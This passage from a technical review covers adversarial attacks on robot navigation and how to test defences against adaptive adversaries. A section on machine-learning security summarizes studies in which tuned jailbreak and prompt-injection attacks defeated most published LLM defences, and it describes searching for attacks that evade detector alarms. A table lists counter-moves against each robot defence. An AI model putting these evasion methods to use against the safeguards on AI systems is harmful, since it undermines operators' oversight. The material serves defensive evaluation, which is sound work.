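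*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) defines a similar barrier function for aircraft. The function is meant to hold against any move a pursuer can make, so it too depends on knowing the pursuer's limits.

### Simulated collisions and feasibility

Sah and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an arena 62 m long and 24 m wide at about 2.5 m/s, usually among 10 or 15 moving obstacles. At each step, a set number of the nearest obstacles attacked by moving in whatever way lowered the safety score fastest. The researchers compared five controllers:

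| Controller | How it handles manoeuvring obstacles | Can it usually find a valid command? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPCBF | Assumes constant velocity | Yes |
| Robust baseline | Assumes the worst rate of change, keeps the same safe set | Yes, by falling back on DPCBF |
| Hard AR-DPCBF | Always enforces the smaller safe set | Less often as obstacles become more capable |
| Soft AR-DPCBF | Enforces DPCBF, penalises leaving the smaller set | Yes |
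| Buffer AR-DPCBF | As above, but the penalty starts before the robot leaves the set | Yes |

Even with no attackers, DPCBF's score fell below zero in 54% of trials with 15 obstacles, because the obstacles accelerated and turned. Only 10% of trials ended in a collision, so most of these failures would have gone unnoticed. Collisions rose steadily as the researchers added attackers.

All three AR-DPCBF versions had fewer failures and collisions than DPCBF. The buffer version did best, followed by the soft version, while the hard version did about as well as the robust baseline. In 600 paired trials with 15 obstacles, the score never fell below zero with any AR-DPCBF version in a trial where it stayed positive with DPCBF. In the run where DPCBF collided, the buffer version kept a clearance of at least 0.93 m.

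When the soft version had to estimate κ, it scored below zero in under 17% of trials and collided in under 7%, compared with 93% and 43% for DPCBF. The buffer version also performed fairly well when obstacles were up to twice as capable as assumed, with collisions rising gradually instead of suddenly.

The proof doesn't cover the two best versions, because both allow the robot to leave the smaller safe set. The defender therefore has to choose between a controller with a guarantee, which may leave the robot without a valid command, and one that works better in simulation but has no guarantee. The attackers reacted to the robot and used its safety score against it, which makes this a harder test than random motion. But they looked only one step ahead, so an adversary who planned to herd the robot into a corner might do more damage. Sah and colleagues haven't tested AR-DPCBF on a real robot.

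### Training against an adversarial obstacle

A robot can learn to avoid a hostile obstacle through practice instead of calculating a safe set. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) did this with a simulated Unitree Go1, the four-legged robot that Szvoren and colleagues attacked. Their method, Hi-QARL, trains two programs against each other, one steering the robot to a target and the other moving an obstacle sideways to get in its way.

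Hi-QARL begins with an obstacle that moves almost at random and makes it more purposeful as the robot improves, because a skilled opponent at the start would stop the robot from learning anything. A separate program controls the robot's legs.

The final test used a trained adversarial obstacle and two randomly placed stationary obstacles that had not been in the training environment. The table gives the success rates over ten training runs. The paper prints them as 0.39% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake.

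| Training | Probable success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One stationary obstacle | 0% |
| One randomly moving obstacle | 0% |
| Adversarial obstacle, without the gradual increase | 13% |
| Hi-QARL | 39% |

Training against an adversary clearly helped, but even the best robot failed about 61% of the time when the room contained two unfamiliar obstacles. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that it can handle only one obstacle at a time. They didn't report training a new adversary against the finished robot, which would have shown whether it had weaknesses that the original adversary hadn't exposed.

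An adversary can find such weaknesses without touching the robot. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained robots in simulation to load boxes onto a cart while a person moved at random on the other side of a road that neither could cross. They then trained the simulated person to lower the robot's score. The person learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot froze. Attacks learned on one robot often worked on another, and one such attack lowered a robot's average score by 6.05 points on a task with a maximum score of 6.

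The person's position was irrelevant to the task, but the robots had seen only a small range of positions in training. When Lim and Soh retrained them with a person who walked over a wider area, the attacks had almost no effect. This retraining was practical in a small simulated world with two boxes and one person. A warehouse has too many combinations of people, pallets and vehicles for training to cover them all.

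### The price of larger margins

A larger safety margin makes the robot easier to delay. If the robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s for 3 m at each blind corner, it loses 4 seconds per corner, or 40 seconds on a route with ten. An adversary could increase the delay by leaving boxes that create more blind corners. The extra clearance in AR-DPCBF also lets an oncoming obstacle make the robot turn aside from farther away. Sah and colleagues found that the safer controllers took longer paths, and that adding attackers lengthened the paths more than it increased collisions.

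A robot that plans for the worst that everyone around it could do may find no safe way forward in a crowd, which is known as the freezing robot problem. An adversary could cause something similar by making an obstacle seem more dangerous than it is. In the simulations, the controller ran about every 0.06 seconds. If a forged reading changed an obstacle's apparent speed by 0.1 m/s in that time, the estimator would record an acceleration of 1.7 m/s², which is more than the robot's 1.40 m/s². The hard version might then find no valid command, while the soft versions would probably steer much farther away than necessary.

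The defender can reduce this drawback by making the margin depend on speed, much as Wan and colleagues suggested for self-driving cars. At 0.25 m/s, the robot in the stopping example needs only 11 cm to stop, so it can creep past a suspicious box instead of waiting behind it. To move that slowly, a car-like robot would have to give up AR-DPCBF's guarantee and rely on stopping before it hits anything.

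## Testing a defence against an adversary who adapts

Slower driving, short detours, random routes and detectors must together withstand an adversary who has studied them. A test that only replays a known attack doesn't measure this, because an adversary whose attack stops working will try another. Machine-learning researchers have often tested defences this way, and their later tests show how misleading the results can be.

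### Lessons from machine-learning security

For over a decade, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how many of these defences failed against attacks designed for them. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tried. Later teams bypassed seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and then all thirteen in a set published between 2018 and 2020.

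Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of large language models with attacks tuned to each defence. Some defences were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers, and others to stop instructions hidden in an email or web page from taking control of the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate was 2% with a standard set of attacks and 96% with a tuned one.

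*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent campaign that generated over 20,000 attacks automatically. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so a test that stopped after 200 rounds would have passed them. Adaptive testing can also identify a defence worth keeping, as it did with a filter on the model's output that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

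Printed patterns that hide people from a camera are closer to a crate in an aisle. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against them in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Attacks designed to beat SAC easily bypassed it, but those designed to beat PAD had little effect. They attribute this partly to PAD's complexity, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve the attack. This is a weak reason to trust PAD, because the seven defences from 2018 also obstructed this calculation and other methods still defeated them.

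The success rates don't transfer to robots, where one attempt may mean carrying a crate into a building. Defences for robots still need adaptive testing, especially against map injection, which an adversary can rehearse thousands of times in a simulator.

### A test procedure

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a written test protocol for software agents. The attacker knows the defender's policy, and the tester compares the results with an undefended system. A robot operator could adapt it as follows:

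1. Write down the adversary's limits: what they know, how many obstacles they can add, whether they place, forge or inject them, and when. Limit the size and position of the obstacles too.
2. Run every trip without an attack, with the defence off and then on. Attack the undefended robot to find out how much damage the defence has to prevent, and repeat with obstacles in random positions.
3. Test the defended robot against a fixed adversary, starting with the attack that worked best on the undefended robot.
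4. Let a reactive adversary watch the robot and choose when to act.
5. Stop changing the defence, give its full design to a defence-aware adversary, and let that adversary search for the most damaging attack, with fixed and reactive timing.
6. Repeat the worst attacks on the real robot.
7. After any change to the defence, go back to step 5.

The limits in step 1 keep the test meaningful. Without a minimum distance from the goal, like the one Tang and colleagues set for their boxes, the adversary can block the office door. The random positions in step 2 separate the effect of where the adversary puts the box from the effect of having an extra box at all.

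*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes fixed attacks as a useful baseline that leaves out what a resourceful adversary would do next. Stopping at step 3 can also lead the defender to choose the wrong defence. For example, random routes can do better than a fixed route against a fixed adversary but worse against a reactive one.

A program can do much of the search in step 5. It picks a position and a time for the obstacle, runs the robot's complete software in a simulator, and records the delay. It then makes small changes to the attempts that caused the longest delays and runs them again. The site audit supplies good starting positions. If the defence includes a detector, the program should also receive the detector's alarm score, as it did in the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, so that it can search for attacks that don't raise alarms.

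The search for attacks should start afresh for each defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI programs that use websites, did this and gave the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback. It counted an attack only if the harm came before the first alarm. A robot test should also count harm that comes after an alarm, because an alarm doesn't shorten a detour unless the robot or its staff act on it.

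A weak search for attacks can make a poor defence look good. An adversary who knows the defence should almost always do more damage than one who ignores it, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats similar damage from both as a warning that the attack doesn't suit the defence. A calculated worst case is another check. The longest trip through corridor B that one blockage can cause is 30 m. If the search finds nothing worse than 26 m, it has missed an attack, and if it finds a 33 m trip, the map or the model is wrong.

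People should search for attacks too. In a competition with over 500 participants, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven, with hundreds of people against one program, but people may still think of attacks that nobody programmed. A site could give a few employees the defence's documentation and some cardboard boxes, and ask them to try to defeat it.

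The tests need the complete robot because deceiving one component doesn't always cause harm. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of sensor attacks that Apollo smooths the tracks of moving objects before predicting their motion, which can absorb errors that would mislead a predictor tested alone. A defence can also fail even though its detector is correct, for example if the detector flags a forged box a second after the robot has turned back. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines whether safety controllers keep a vehicle safe once the defences at its sensors have failed. A tester can check this on a robot by switching off the detector for some runs.

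### Counter-moves for each defence

An adaptive search can still miss an attack if the tester doesn't allow the right kind of move. At a minimum, the adversary should be free to try these:

| Defence | Counter-move |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions and signed messages | Add the obstacle from a compromised program that has permission |
| Checking the map against the scan | Inject the obstacle just beyond the lidar's clear view |
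| Detecting forged objects | Keep forging the same object across many scans |
| Detecting suspicious placement | Use a slightly less costly position |
| Waiting for obstacles to clear | Remove them quickly on several trips, then leave one |
| Replanning with a guaranteed limit | Block the way back |
| Routes with short detours | Use two blockages instead of one |
| Random routes | Wait to see which route the robot takes |
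| Collision avoidance | Move gently, then suddenly accelerate or turn |
| Stopping or asking for help | Set off alarms on purpose |

How long a forged object persists matters a great deal. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) inserted false vehicles into recorded drives for 32 scans each, about 3.2 seconds. In the hardest test, with dense forgeries that stayed at one spot on the road, object detectors that used a single scan accepted 32% to 37% of the forgeries. Detectors that combined several scans accepted 45% to 54%, so a longer history gave no protection by itself. The researchers suspect the cause is a common training method in which developers paste copies of objects into scans, much as an attacker would.

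ATLAS shows why ADoPT needs to be tested against a lasting forgery, but not how well it would do, because ATLAS simulated the forgeries and tested ordinary object detectors. For a robot, 3.2 seconds is also too short, since an attacker may need 24 seconds of continuous forgery to turn the robot back from deep in a corridor.

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) took the unusual step of attacking their own detector of forged objects, *Shadow-Catcher*. They report that it remained robust to attacks designed to undermine its shadow check. Attackers' lasers have improved much since then, so the test needs repeating. Shadow-Catcher takes at most about 0.02 seconds per object on average, which makes it more practical on a moving robot than ADoPT.

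Even if a robot detects every forged object, an attacker may still be able to corrupt its estimate of its own position. Nagata and colleagues point out that CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT protect object detection but not this estimate. A fair test therefore includes an attack on it.

A tester can't reliably find the worst pair of blockages by finding the worst single one and adding a second. Suppose two 20 m aisles lead to the goal, the only other route is 60 m long, and the robot can see at the entrance whether an aisle is blocked. Blocking one aisle adds no distance, but blocking both adds 40 m. A search that picks the most damaging obstacle first could miss this pair because neither blockage causes any delay alone. Tang and colleagues proved that choosing boxes one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible heat-map score, but their proof doesn't extend to delay. The tester should search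 over pairs of obstacles, at least around the site's bottlenecks.

### What to measure

The tester should compare every delay with the undefended robot's normal trip, so that the comparison includes any travel the defence itself adds. The normal trip through corridor A is 20 m and the worst case through corridor B is 30 m, a difference of 10 m. The defence adds 4 m of that to every trip, attacked or not, and the report should list this distance separately.

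The report should give both the worst delay and the mean. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, two defences had almost the same average score for detecting people, 76.5 and 76.1, but their worst scores were 55.8 and 41.0.

Averaging each attack's results separately can also understate the harm from an adversary who can choose a different attack for each route. Suppose one attack delays the robot by 40 seconds on the morning route and not at all on the afternoon route, while another does the opposite. Each averages 20 seconds, but an adversary who picks the more damaging one for each route averages 40. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this kind of scoring, in which the tester takes the most damaging attack in each case before averaging.

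A robot that never arrives has no travel time, and leaving its trip out of the mean delay makes the defence look better than it is. If a robot finishes nine trips 10 seconds late and fails to finish the tenth, the mean delay of the completed trips is 10 seconds. The tester should therefore report the number of failed trips next to the mean. The tester should also count collisions separately, since a robot could reduce its delays by driving into boxes instead of around them.

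A detector's accuracy matters less than what happens to the robot. Zheng and colleagues found that the defence that located the patterns most accurately did not best restore the detection of people. False alarms are easiest to judge per operating hour. The rate Cho and colleagues reported for ADoPT comes to 1,620 false alarms an hour. How many times an hour the robot asks staff for help is also worth recording.

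The tester should record the adversary's effort, measured by hours of preparation, number of attempts, equipment costs and time on site. A defence that forces an intruder to make 50 visits may be useful even if it eventually fails, because staff have 50 chances to notice the intruder. Computing time is a much weaker barrier. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can beat it with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware.

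### How many trials are enough

If no attack succeeds in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. More generally, after n trials without a success, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n if n is large. The limit is about 1% after 300 trials but 63% after three, the number of runs that Szvoren and colleagues made per condition. A similar rule applies to false alarms, so thirty hours without one are still consistent with a rate of one every ten hours.

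The formula assumes that the trials all repeat the same attack or draw attacks at random from the same distribution. If 30 different attacks each fail once, one of them might still work half the time, and an adversary who found it would keep using it. The tester should therefore search widely for attacks and then repeat the most promising ones many times.

These repeats have to be new runs, because the worst result in a large search is partly due to chance. If trip times vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds and the tester tries 100 harmless positions once each, the worst position will appear to cause a delay of about 7.5 seconds.

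Measuring small delays also takes many runs. In the turn, the attack added 0.23 seconds on average. If the standard deviation were 0.5 seconds, three runs per condition would give a standard error of about 0.4 seconds, and reducing it to 0.1 seconds would take 50 runs per condition. At three minutes a trip, 300 trials on a real robot take 15 hours, so most sites will have to search for attacks in simulation and test only the worst ones on the robot.

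### The defences compared

The table lists the strongest adversary that each defence has faced in a test or proof. "Fixed" includes any attack that the researchers set in advance without adapting it to the defence.

| Defence | Strongest adversary | Evidence | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROS 2 permissions and encryption | Defence-aware | Real research car | Stolen keys and compromised programs |
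| RTron's interaction rules | Fixed | Real robot | No obstacle attacks |
| Source records and scan check | None | No trial | Obstacles injected beyond the lidar's view |
| CARLO | Fixed | Recorded drives | Alarms on nearly half of ordinary scans |
| Shadow-Catcher | Defence-aware | Recorded drives | Lasers that can also forge the shadow |
| 3D-TC2 by You and colleagues, and ADoPT | Fixed | Recorded drives | Forgeries that last several scans |
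| Inertial check by Nagata and colleagues | Fixed | Simulation | Slow drift below the alarm threshold |
| PULSAR-Net | Fixed | Real lidar | Forged obstacles, as opposed to jamming |
| Placement detector | None | No trial | Positions just below the threshold |
| RIDS | Fixed | Real robot | Obstacles that leave the robot's motion normal |
| DeLorean | Defence-aware | Simulated drone | Obstacles of any kind |
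| OSCAR | None, random obstacles only | Simulation and real robot | An adversary who teaches it to wait |
| Backtrack and comparison strategy | Reactive and defence-aware | Proof | A blocked retreat |
| Robust length | Defence-aware, one blockage | Proof | A second blockage |
| Random routes | Fixed and defence-aware | Calculations on road maps | An adversary who sees the route first |
| Deceptive routes | Reactive and defence-aware | Analysis and simulation | Robots with only one destination |
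| OcclusionCBF | Any hidden obstacle below a set speed | Proof, simulation and real robot | Obstacles that appear on open floor |
| AR-DPCBF | Reactive and defence-aware | Simulation | Obstacles that hide their full acceleration |
| Hi-QARL | Opponent trained alongside the robot | Simulation | A new opponent trained against the finished robot |
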